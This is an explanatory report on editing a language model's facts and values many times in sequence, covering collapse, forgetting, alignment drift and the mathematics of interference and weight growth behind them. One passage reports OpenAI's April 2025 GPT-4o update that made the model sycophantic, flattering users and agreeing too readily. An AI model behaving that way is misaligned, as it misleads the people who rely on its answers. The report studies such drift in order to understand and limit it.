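# Cumulative drift and collapse when a model's values are edited many times in sequence

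## What does it mean to edit a model's values, and what counts as drift?

In this report, an *edit* is a small, targeted change to a trained language model, meant to alter one fact, judgement or behaviour without training the model again from the start. A *value edit* is an edit or short round of further training meant to change a moral judgement, a priority or a character trait. Researchers first developed model editing for facts, which go out of date faster than it is practical to retrain a model. More recent work applies the same methods, along with short rounds of further training, to values. Most of the evidence about long runs of edits concerns facts, and it is uncertain how much of it carries over to values.

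Developers have several reasons to revise a model's values more than once. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to it in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes most revisions to public feedback, problems found during testing, policy changes, and new capabilities or products. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people and changed the document in response to some of their disagreements with it. OpenAI also revises models to fix faults found in use. In October 2025, for example, it retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expects the written constitution it uses to train its Claude models to change over time. Revising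 a document does not by itself change a model, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec.

### What there is to change

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer uses its weights to add something to those lists. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model that has learned the fact assigns most of the probability to "Seattle". Changing that answer requires altering weights that also contribute to many other answers, because the model has no separate entry for this fact.

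*Locate-then-edit* methods find the layer thought to store an association and rewrite it with a computed weight change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find the layer, they gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a factual prompt and scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect.

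They then treated one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a look-up table. A "key" vector k, standing for the subject, goes in, and a "value" vector comes out that carries what the model has learned about the subject. (This sense of "value" has nothing to do with morals.) To install a new fact, ROME computes the key, searches for an output v that makes the model give the desired answer, and replaces W with

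W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v and the old output Wk. This matrix turns k into v while changing the table's other associations as little as possible, in squared error.

In *fine-tuning*, the developer supplies examples of the desired text and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to make that text more probable. The developer doesn't need to know where anything is stored in the model. *LoRA* is a variant that uses less computing power. It trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed, so the developer can later remove the addition. *Preference training* uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer. In one common version, PPO (proximal policy optimization), a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the language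 model then trains on answers it has just produced to achieve higher scores. *On-policy training* means training a model on its own fresh outputs rather than on text written elsewhere. DPO (direct preference optimization) drops the reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

A developer can also put an instruction in the prompt instead of changing the weights. OpenAI did this in January 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the system prompt, the text that the developer places before the user's. Such instructions can accumulate and contradict one another, but deleting them restores the old behaviour exactly. Changes to the weights can be undone exactly only if someone kept a copy of the earlier weights.

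### A factual edit beside a moral one

The standard example of a factual edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) is a similar benchmark for moral edits. It stores each edit as an action, a verb and a judgement, where factual benchmarks use a subject, a relation and an object. One of its more than 1,200 templates takes the action "cheating on an exam" and replaces the judgement "dishonesty" with "creativity". The change is deliberately perverse. Models already give conventional moral answers most of the time, so Ripa and Davies reason that a method able to push a model away from those answers could also make the changes people would want.

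In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish edits to a model's judgement from edits to its behaviour. A judgement edit changes the model's verdict on a given act, while a behaviour edit changes what the model does in a given situation. The two need not change together, since a model might learn to call an act wrong and still perform it.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes three tests that have become standard for factual edits. *Reliability* measures whether the model now produces the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. *Generalisation* measures whether it also does so for prompts with the same meaning. *Locality* measures how much unrelated behaviour the edit has left unchanged.

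| Test | Factual edit | Moral edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The Eiffel Tower is in" → Rome | "Cheating on an exam demonstrates" → creativity |
| Generalisation | "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is" → Rome | "Bending the rules during an exam demonstrates" → creativity |
| Locality | "The Space Needle is in" → still Seattle | "Lying on a job application demonstrates" → still dishonesty |

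The moral column is less certain than the factual one. Ripa and Davies use "bending the rules" as a paraphrase of cheating, but it is a milder accusation. It is also fairly clear what else should change after the Eiffel Tower edit. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) asks raters whether a longer passage about the tower fits its new location, and a passage that places it in "Rome, Italy" does. An edit that makes a model describe cheating as creative doesn't settle whether the model should also rate plagiarism more favourably. Someone has to decide which judgements count as unrelated before locality can be measured.

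A model's answer to a single prompt is also weak evidence of its values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) infers values from many answers. Its test set has 550 questions across 11 topics, all of which call for a normative judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. The model answers each question five times, and another model estimates how likely each answer is to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The averages of these estimates represent the model's value on that topic. Subtracting the averages at one point in training from those at a later point gives the size of the shift.

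### One edit after another

*Sequential editing* applies edits one after another, each to the model the last one left. *Batch editing* applies many at once. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) adds a combination of the two, in which batches are applied in sequence. A batch method can fit all its changes together against one set of starting weights, whereas the hundredth edit in a sequence starts from weights that the first ninety-nine have already changed. Ripa and Davies applied up to 300 moral edits to GPT-2 XL in a batch, so their result is poor evidence about how sequential edits accumulate. The *task vector*, which later methods rely on, is the difference between the weights after a round of training and the weights before it.

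In a sequence, locality also depends on which model is the baseline. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) defines it by comparing the model after edit i with the model after edit i − 1. Suppose each of 100 edits changes a random 1% of unrelated answers, and no answer ever changes back. Locality would be 99% after every edit, but only about 37% of the original answers would remain at the end (0.99^100). Comparing the final model with the unedited model would show this loss.

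A model can score well on all three tests and still have damaged skills that none of the test prompts exercise. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), a study of factual edits, therefore adds separate tests of general ability, including whether the model can still tell if one sentence follows from another. *KLOD* (2026) also reports a capability score alongside the usual three scores after 3,000 factual edits.

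A sequence can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different measurements.

*Collapse* is a sharp loss of general ability, which can be severe enough that the model produces incoherent text. It is the easiest to notice once it has happened, because the model fails at tasks unrelated to any edit.

*Forgetting* is the loss of an earlier edit or skill after later training. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn in stages, gives the usual formula, which subtracts the model's final score on each earlier task from its best score before the final round, then averages the differences. If a model's best score on a task was 80% and its final score is 65%, its forgetting on that task is 15 percentage points.

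*Alignment drift* is an unintended change in values or safety behaviour that no edit was meant to touch. Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" more broadly, for any shift in expressed values during training, wanted or not. An unwanted shift occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days. It had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later judged that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It believes that the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode shows that a model can drift without collapsing, but it is not evidence about long sequences of edits, because the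 changes arrived together. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed fixes to both training and system prompts, which would themselves be further value edits.

### When change is the point

Chen and colleagues' formula counts intended changes in a model's values as forgetting. Suppose a developer trains a model in round two to refuse a certain kind of request, then changes its policy and trains the model in round six to help with that request in a limited way. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 5%, the formula gives 90 points of forgetting, though the developer would call the change a success. Something similar happened in September 2025, when OpenAI replaced the refusal style in its Model Spec with what it calls "safe completion", meant to give more helpful answers near safety boundaries. Anyone still scoring models by the old style would have recorded a decline.

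Drift has to be measured on what was meant to stay the same. In practice, this requires a record, updated before each round, of which earlier edits are still in force and which the new round replaces. Losing an edit that is still in force is forgetting, and a shift in a value that no edit addressed is alignment drift. If a later edit deliberately reverses an earlier one, losing the earlier edit is neither, and if the old behaviour survives, the later edit has failed. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training. They observe that old factual knowledge is usually worth keeping, while an old norm may conflict with a new one, and then somebody has to decide which prevails. They add that most current methods deal with the fading of old norms but don't address conflicts between old and new norms.

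A deliberate revision to a model's values can still be poorly founded. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some pairs were repeated, and on average people changed their answer to the same pair around 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some of these changes may reflect second thoughts that an AI system ought to follow, but others are probably due to fatigue or inattention. A developer who retrained a model after every new round of opinion would write much of that noise into the weights.

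### Measuring distance with KL divergence

Many of the methods for limiting drift need a number for how far a model has moved. The usual choice is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every outcome x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*. The result is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

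Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. After an edit the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Measured from the edited model to the original, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

and in the other direction it is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The two figures differ because the formula weights each outcome by its probability under the first model named. The original model says "no" half the time and the edited model rarely does, so this mismatch adds heavily to the second sum. Any reported KL figure therefore needs a stated direction. PPO training usually penalises the KL with the model in training first and the reference second.

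The reference is the *anchor model*, which may stay fixed through a whole sequence of edits or be updated after each round. A *trust region* limits how far one update may move the model, and KL divergence is one way to set that limit. ROME includes a small penalty of this type. While searching for the new output v, it keeps the model's predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to those of the unedited model, so that the edit can change the tower's location to Rome withoutJchanging what kind of thing the model represents it as.

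KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the edit in the example had moved the model to 0.1 for yes and 0.9 for no, neither figure would have changed.

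## What happens to a model after thousands of edits to its facts?

All the edits in this section are to facts. Until 2024, researchers mostly tested an editing method by making one edit, scoring it, and restoring the original model before making the next. Early that year, three groups began checking how edits affected the rest of the model and what happened as they accumulated.

### The collapses of 2024

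Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with 7 billion weights each, using facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. They then scored the models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic word problems, summarisation and dialogue. When they applied ROME edits one after another, the scores fluctuated but trended downwards. KN (Knowledge Neurons), which adjusts individual neurons linked to a fact, did far more damage. One KN edit changed less than 1% of LLaMA-1's weights and took its scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero. They also tested batch editing, which makes many edits in a single change to the weights. For this they used MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers. In most cases, scores fell as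 the batch grew.

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested how many edits GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, could take. The edits were deliberately false statements from the CounterFact dataset. With ROME, they ran four random samples of 1,000 statements, one edit at a time. Nearly every new edit worked until a breaking point, which came after between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the run. After that, the model had forgotten almost all its earlier edits and could no longer do any of the four language tasks in the test, such as judging sentiment or recognising a paraphrase. Models lasted longer with MEMIT, and in a run of 2,000 single edits, GPT-J reached its breaking point after about 1,400.

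A single edit can also make a model collapse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model stopped producing coherent text. They then applied each edit in CounterFact to a fresh copy of the model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 1,000. 77 edits collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama-2 7B. The most damaging edit to Llama-2 cut its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68% to 0.1%, and its accuracy on a test of physical common sense from 78% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

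These dangerous facts were a small minority, 107 after removing duplicates between models, but a long sequence of edits is likely to include some of them. Yang and colleagues edited all 107 in sequence, using four methods on three models, and in nearly every combination the model collapsed within 60 edits. When they edited 107 ordinary facts for comparison, ROME left Llama-2 almost intact. MEMIT seems to have damaged it, as its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 19% to 1%, although Yang and colleagues concluded that MEMIT preserved the model's abilities too.

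ROME's code computed the keys for each fact inconsistently, which caused some of its fragility. Later researchers, including Yang's group, switched to a corrected version.

### Why the usual scores were too high

The 2024 studies showed that edits could damage the rest of a model, but most researchers still believed that the edits themselves worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) challenged that belief by comparing the usual test of an edit with one closer to ordinary use.

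The usual test uses *teacher forcing*, supplying the correct answer word by word as the model answers. Suppose an edit should make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, but the edited model would start its answer with "Albert". The test marks that word wrong, replaces it with "Wilhelm", and asks for the next word. The model may well then produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen", scoring two out of three even though a user would have received a wrong answer.

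The usual test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any errors that follow. One edited model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The question is also normally worded exactly as it was in the edit, with no instructions around it.

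For their realistic test, Yang and colleagues put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped naturally, and had a second model judge the answer. They first tested single edits, each on a fresh model. On ZsRE, average reliability fell from about 96% under the usual test to 44% under the realistic one. On QAEdit, their new set of 19,249 questions from public question-answering datasets, it fell from 96% to 39%. Since the drop was nearly as large on ZsRE, the older dataset, harder questions can't explain most of it.

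The cut-off greatly affected the scores. With the instruction in place, letting Llama-3-8B finish its answers lowered ROME's reliability from 78% to 56%. Without the instruction, the same change lowered the reliability of masked fine-tuning (FT-M), which trains only on the words of the new answer, from 100% to 20%.

Gupta and colleagues had found a related problem a year earlier. After successfully editing a model to answer ZsRE questions, they rephrased each question as a sentence to complete, and the model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time. For example, after an edit, GPT-2 XL answered "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but it completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

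Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits, one after another, on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. The table averages their results over the three models, or over the first two for MEND, which doesn't run on Llama-3. WISE and GRACE store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Method | Reliability, usual test | Reliability, realistic test | Locality, realistic test |
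|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 95% | 40.5% | 9% |
| WISE | 69% | 11% | 10% |
| GRACE | 38% | 2% | 100% |
| ROME (corrected) | 7% | 0.1% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues report an average realistic reliability of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but this appears to be a mistake. Their detailed results average 9.3% with FT-M included and about 2.8% without it.

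FT-M's 40.5% was also less of a success than it looks, because its locality was only 9%. It kept many of its edits but disrupted most of the model's unrelated knowledge. GRACE, by contrast, left unrelated answers untouched, but the model almost never used the new facts.

Applying the edits in larger batches didn't make the methods reliable either. On Llama-3-8B, no batch size gave more than 30% reliability after 1,000 edits. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 in a single batch, which avoids sequential editing, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time.

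### Slow decline, then a sudden break

The runs by Gupta and colleagues show most clearly how the damage develops. ROME seemed to work for hundreds of edits, since each one successfully added its new fact. But over those edits, the model's answers about similar subjects got steadily worse, some earlier edits disappeared, and scores on the language tasks slipped. Then a single edit made the model unusable, and at the same moment the distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values rose sharply.

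Gupta and colleagues call these final edits "disabling edits", and they tested whether the earlier edits contributed to the damage. For ROME they didn't, since the same edit ruined a fresh model when it was applied first. ROME's breaking point probably varied so much between samples because it depended on when a dangerous fact happened to come up. The edit that ended MEMIT's run did not ruin a fresh model, so the earlier edits must have left the model vulnerable. MEMIT's collapse is therefore the better example of cumulative damage, while ROME's shows that a short sequence isn't necessarily safe.

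Other methods didn't follow the two-phase pattern. Models fine-tuned with a limit on the size of each weight change lost earlier edits quickly, but Gupta and colleagues saw no sudden break. Models edited with MEND lost earlier edits almost immediately. The decline can be much faster than in the 2024 runs. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to give Llama-3-8B five batches of 20 edits in sequence, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but became much less effective as later batches were added, and the later batches never worked as well as the first had initially.

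Edit success and general ability fail together when the model collapses, at least for ROME on GPT-J. Before that point, one can decline before the other. Under MEMIT, GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed, while GPT-J forgot some earlier edits but largely kept its task scores.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker split after 17,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method designed to protect existing knowledge. The model still gave the new answer 63% of the time, but its score on questions that required combining two facts fell from 26% before editing to nearly zero.

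### How many edits can current methods survive?

Researchers have now tested models well past 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods over roughly 20,000 edits in *More Edits, More Stable*. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 91% of the time with their own method, StableEdit, 90% with UltraEdit, and 0.1% with MEMIT. Gu, Huang and colleagues used UltraEdit to make 2 million edits to the same model from a larger dataset and reported 83%. Another method, *MEMOIR* (2025), reached 87% on Llama-3 after 15,000 ZsRE edits.

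Researchers have tested general ability over far fewer edits. Ma and colleagues tracked five language tasks up to 30,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the model edited with StableEdit performed about as well as the unedited one. Gu, Huang and colleagues found much the same for UltraEdit after 20,000 edits, on tasks that included MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but they did not test general ability after 2 million edits. Most of these tasks ask for a simple classification, which a model might still manage after losing harder skills. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) includes mathematics and coding tests, and reports that its method, RLSEdit, preserved those skills better than ROME, MEMIT or fine-tuning over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

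When edits are applied in batches, the number of edits also overstates the length of the sequence. Ma and colleagues applied 100 edits at each step, as Gu, Huang and colleagues did for UltraEdit, so a run of 20,000 edits changed the weights only 200 times. The *Mirage* experiment applied 1,000 edits one at a time, so it changed the weights 1,000 times. The 2-million-edit run changed them more often, about 20,000 times, but it did not include the ability tests.

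Results for the same method vary widely too. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gu, Huang and colleagues report 74% for AlphaEdit, while Ma and colleagues report 86%. *MEMOIR* reports 2% for AlphaEdit on Llama-3 after only 7,000 edits. On Mistral-7B, both 20,000-edit comparisons report 0% for AlphaEdit. A claim that a method survives some number of edits therefore means little unless it states the model, the dataset and the number of edits per step.

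The tests behind these records mostly have the faults that Yang and colleagues found. The headline scores compare the model's top prediction with the target answer, and Ma and colleagues concede that matching tokens may not fully capture whether an edit worked. GRACE, for example, scores 99% after 15,000 ZsRE edits in *MEMOIR*'s comparison, but under realistic testing in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, on the same dataset and with Llama-3-8B, it scored 4% after a single edit.

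The scores for unedited models point to another weakness. In FEVER, a dataset used in both comparisons, the model must judge whether a claim is true or false, so guessing should be right about half the time. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.02%. It can't have been that bad at judging claims, and its answers presumably didn't match the format the test required. Some of the rise to over 95% after editing must then come from learning that format. The same effect may explain why accuracy on supposedly unrelated questions, the locality score, rose from 27% to 69% after 20,000 UltraEdit edits on the dataset that Gu, Huang and colleagues built. They count this as a good result, and more correct answers are welcome, but it means that the edits changed a lot of behaviour that should have stayed the same.

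Gu, Huang and colleagues also ran a more realistic check. They let the model write up to 512 tokens and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judge the answers using the template from the *Mirage* paper. They reported that UltraEdit still led the other methods, but they ran this check only on ZsRE because of the cost. A lead over methods that have mostly collapsed is also weaker evidence than a high score.

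*EtCon* (2025) uses realistic testing throughout. Its method remained stable over 3,000 ZsRE edits, while FT-M's reliability fell from 17% to almost nothing. In its main comparison, on two models and three datasets, the average of reliability, generalisation and locality was between 44% and 57%, and locality alone was between 24% and 34%. These scores are much higher than the *Mirage* results but still far below the 90% scores of the longer runs.

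Long runs of factual edits may also be easier than the sequences a developer would need to edit values. Gupta and colleagues never edited the same subject twice, but a developer revising values would probably return to the same few topics. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests edits that share a subject and checks whether the model can use the new facts when following instructions. With the paper's own method on Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score fell from 67% after 20 consecutive edits to 59% after 40.

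## Why do stacked edits damage a model?

Repeated editing damages a layer in two main ways. Each edit slightly changes the layer's output for facts it wasn't meant to affect, and these errors add up. The layer's weights also tend to grow, which makes later edits larger and gives the layer too much influence over the rest of the model. Researchers have explained both effects for locate-then-edit methods, and all the measurements below come from edits to facts.

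### How an edit reaches an unrelated fact

ROME and its successors treat a weight matrix W as a look-up table that turns a subject's key k into an output Wk. Suppose an edit has to change the output for the key k* from Wk* to a new vector v*. The required change is δ = v* − Wk*, and the length of δ is the size of the edit. Written out in full, ROME's formula is

W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C is the covariance of the keys in ordinary text. The added matrix is a single column, δ, multiplied by a single row, so it has *rank one*. When a key enters the edited layer, the row turns it into one number, and the layer adds that multiple of δ to its output. For k* itself the number is exactly 1, so the output changes by δ, as intended. For any other key k′, the change is

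W′k′ − Wk′ = pδ, where p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number p is the *overlap* between the two keys. If p is 0, the edit doesn't change the output for the other fact. If p is 0.02, that output shifts by 2% of the edit, in the same direction.

The matrix C usually reduces the overlap by discounting features that most keys share. Suppose keys have only two components, which vary independently and have average squares of 4 and 1. Take k* = (2, 1) and k′ = (2, −0.5). Without C, the overlap would be 3.5/5 = 0.7, mainly because both keys have a large first component, as most keys do. With C, it is 0.5/2 = 0.25. But no correction can bring every overlap to zero once a layer has to represent more facts than it has dimensions, even if it has thousands of dimensions. A three-dimensional space, for example, has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions.

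### How the errors add up

After n edits, the total error in the output for k′ is

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

Suppose every overlap has size 0.02 and all the edits are equally large. If 1,000 edits push the output the same way, the total error is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 times the size of one edit. Since one edit is large enough to replace a fact, an error that size would overwhelm the original answer. If the signs of the overlaps are random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total is 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.6 times the size of one edit.

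The same sum explains forgetting. Each edit adds error to the facts edited before it, so the first edit in a sequence receives the most interference and the last receives none. This fits the MEMIT experiment in which the model recalled the first batch of 20 facts less well as later batches were added.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this sum for long sequences of edits. They then measured the overlap between every pair of 128 facts from CounterFact, in every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. Every layer of every model had some overlap. The values averaged zero and most were close to it, but the distribution had heavy tails, meaning large overlaps were much more common than a bell curve would predict. Larger models generally had less overlap than smaller ones in the same family, and later layers had more than earlier ones.

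The subjects with the largest overlaps tended to be related. In the first layer of four of the models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Editing that layer to make Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which different companies make, also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer. A single edit with an overlap of 0.95 does as much damage as about 2,250 edits with overlaps of 0.02 and random signs. ROME normally edits a middle layer, where the overlapping pairs may be different.

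Hu and colleagues call these overlaps the fundamental reason that long sequences of edits fail, and they argue that the interference grows linearly without limit. Their derivation shows that editing can't be perfectly lossless when keys overlap, but it is less convincing about how fast the damage grows. Overlaps that average zero should mostly cancel, as in the random-sign example, so linear growth requires something that makes the errors add in the same direction.

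### When the errors stop cancelling

One thing that can line them up is similarity between the changes that the edits make. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, separate this from the overlap between keys. The squared length of the total error is the sum, over every pair of edits i and j, of

pᵢpⱼ(δᵢ · δⱼ)

The dot product δᵢ · δⱼ is large when two edits push the output in similar directions and zero when they push in perpendicular ones. With 1,000 edits of size 1 again, each with an overlap of +0.02, pairing each edit with itself contributes 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4 to the squared error. If all the edits push in perpendicular directions, the other 999,000 pairs add nothing, and the error is √0.4, or about 0.6. If they all push in the same direction, those pairs add 399.6, and the error is 20. Because there are so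 many pairs, even an average similarity of 0.1, where 1 means identical directions, raises the squared error to 40.4 and the error to 6.4.

Cao and colleagues tracked this kind of error while editing GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B with CounterFact. Edit success fell as the error rose, and fell sharply once the error passed a threshold. A threshold is plausible because a model can keep giving the right answer until the error makes some wrong answer score higher. A threshold would also help explain why edited models can seem undamaged for hundreds of edits and then fail.

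Cao and colleagues also compared two ways to reduce the error. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit produced much smaller overlaps between keys than MEMIT, but its performance still declined over a long run. They therefore built DeltaEdit, which keeps AlphaEdit's treatment of keys and, when interference is high, forces each new δ to be nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top prediction 94% of the time with DeltaEdit and 77% with AlphaEdit, and locality was 34% and 18%, respectively. On ZsRE the two methods were almost equal, at about 95% and 94%. Cao and colleagues suggest that the answers in ZsRE resemble one another less, so there was less interference to remove. They didn't test that explanation separately, but it is what the formula predicts.

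### How the weights grow

The *norm* of a weight matrix measures its overall size. It is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. How fast the norm grows under repeated editing depends on how the updates relate to one another and to the existing weights. The table shows three cases, all starting from a norm of 100.

| Type of growth | After 500 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 2,500 edits |
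|---|---|---|---|
| Updates of size 1, perpendicular to the weights and to each other | 102 | 105 | 112 |
| Updates of size 1, all in the direction of the original weights | 600 | 1,100 | 2,600 |
| Each edit adds 0.2% to the norm | 272 | 737 | 14,800 |

Suppose a model's weights start with a norm of 100 and are edited 2,500 times. If each edit has length 1 and is perpendicular to the starting weights and to every other edit, the squares add, so the final norm is √(100² + 2,500), or about 112. If the edits all point in the same direction as the starting weights, the lengths add and the norm reaches 2,600. If each edit instead increases the norm by 0.2%, the first edit adds only 0.2, but the final norm is about 14,800, or 148 times its starting size. After 1,000 edits, this compound growth has still produced a smaller norm than the second case, but it later produces a much larger one.

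Real runs with locate-then-edit methods resemble the third case, according to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, a paper they later renamed *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. They begin with an exact equation for a single edit. If C is left out for simplicity, the squared norm after the edit is

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖Wk*‖²) / ‖k*‖²

Without C, the update is δk*ᵀ/‖k*‖². Adding it to W gives a matrix whose squared norm is the sum of the old squared norm, the update's squared norm ‖δ‖²/‖k*‖², and a cross term 2(δ · Wk*)/‖k*‖². Because v* = Wk* + δ, the last two terms add up to the fraction in the equation. With C included, the same result holds for a rescaled version of W.

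The weights therefore grow when an edit replaces an output with a longer one, and they would shrink if the new output were shorter. The algebra doesn't determine which will happen, so Liu and colleagues measured it. The squared lengths of both the old and the new outputs rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², but the line for the new outputs was steeper. Each edit then adds to ‖W‖² an amount roughly proportional to its current value, so the growth compounds.

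Liu and colleagues prove the equation for one edit. They describe the exponential growth as formally proved too, but that result also relies on the fitted straight lines, which cover only the range of edits they observed. Their data do support exponential growth over that range, since the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly with the number of edits for both Llama-3 and GPT-J.

They also recorded when each method collapsed, which they defined as the first checkpoint where a combined score for edit success, generalisation and locality on CounterFact fell to 60 or below. Llama-3-8B, edited one fact at a time, collapsed after 400 edits with MEMIT and 4,000 with AlphaEdit. GPT-J collapsed after 1,600 edits with MEMIT and 17,000 with AlphaEdit. GPT-J edited with MEMIT had broken down at a similar point, 1,400 edits, in 2024.

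### Does weight growth cause the collapse?

Growth and collapse could occur together without one causing the other. Liu and colleagues tested this by rescaling every new output v* to a fixed length while keeping its direction. They set the length by making 1,000 trial edits on the original model and averaging the squared lengths of the outputs. Rescaling curbed the growth, and on Llama-3-8B it delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit no longer collapsed in a run of 20,877 edits.

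The benefit of rescaling doesn't seem to come simply from making each edit weaker. In a test of 1,000 single edits, each on a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B, MEMIT succeeded 98.2% of the time with or without rescaling. The exact length wasn't critical. With AlphaEdit, fixed lengths from 4.6 to 6.0 gave final scores within one point of each other after 4,000 edits.

The effect of edit order is further evidence of a feedback loop. Liu and colleagues sorted the first 4,000 CounterFact edits by the length of the output that MEMIT needed on the original model. After 300 edits, MEMIT's combined score was 85 with the smallest edits first and 52 with the largest first. For AlphaEdit, the scores after 1,500 edits were 83 and 55. The two orderings had applied different edits by those points, so harder facts might explain part of the gap. But with rescaling, the order changed the scores by less than 3 points,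 which suggests that large early edits do harm mainly by inflating later ones.

This test doesn't fully separate weight growth from interference. Limiting the length of v* also limits δ, and every term in the interference sum is proportional to δ. But MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits even though its weights no longer grew explosively, so weight growth can't be the only cause.

### Edits that push too hard

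Another problem with these methods is that their search for v*, which raises the new answer's probability step by step, usually continues long after that answer has become the most likely one. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found this in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), which they later renamed *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*.

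The edited model then assigns much higher probability to its new facts than to the ones it learned in training. The unedited Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 49% to correct answers on factual prompts. Edited facts averaged 75% with AlphaEdit, 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET, a batched version of ROME. Gupta and colleagues suspected that this overconfidence contributed to the loss of other abilities, so they stopped the search as soon as the new answer was the most probable one in every context it used.

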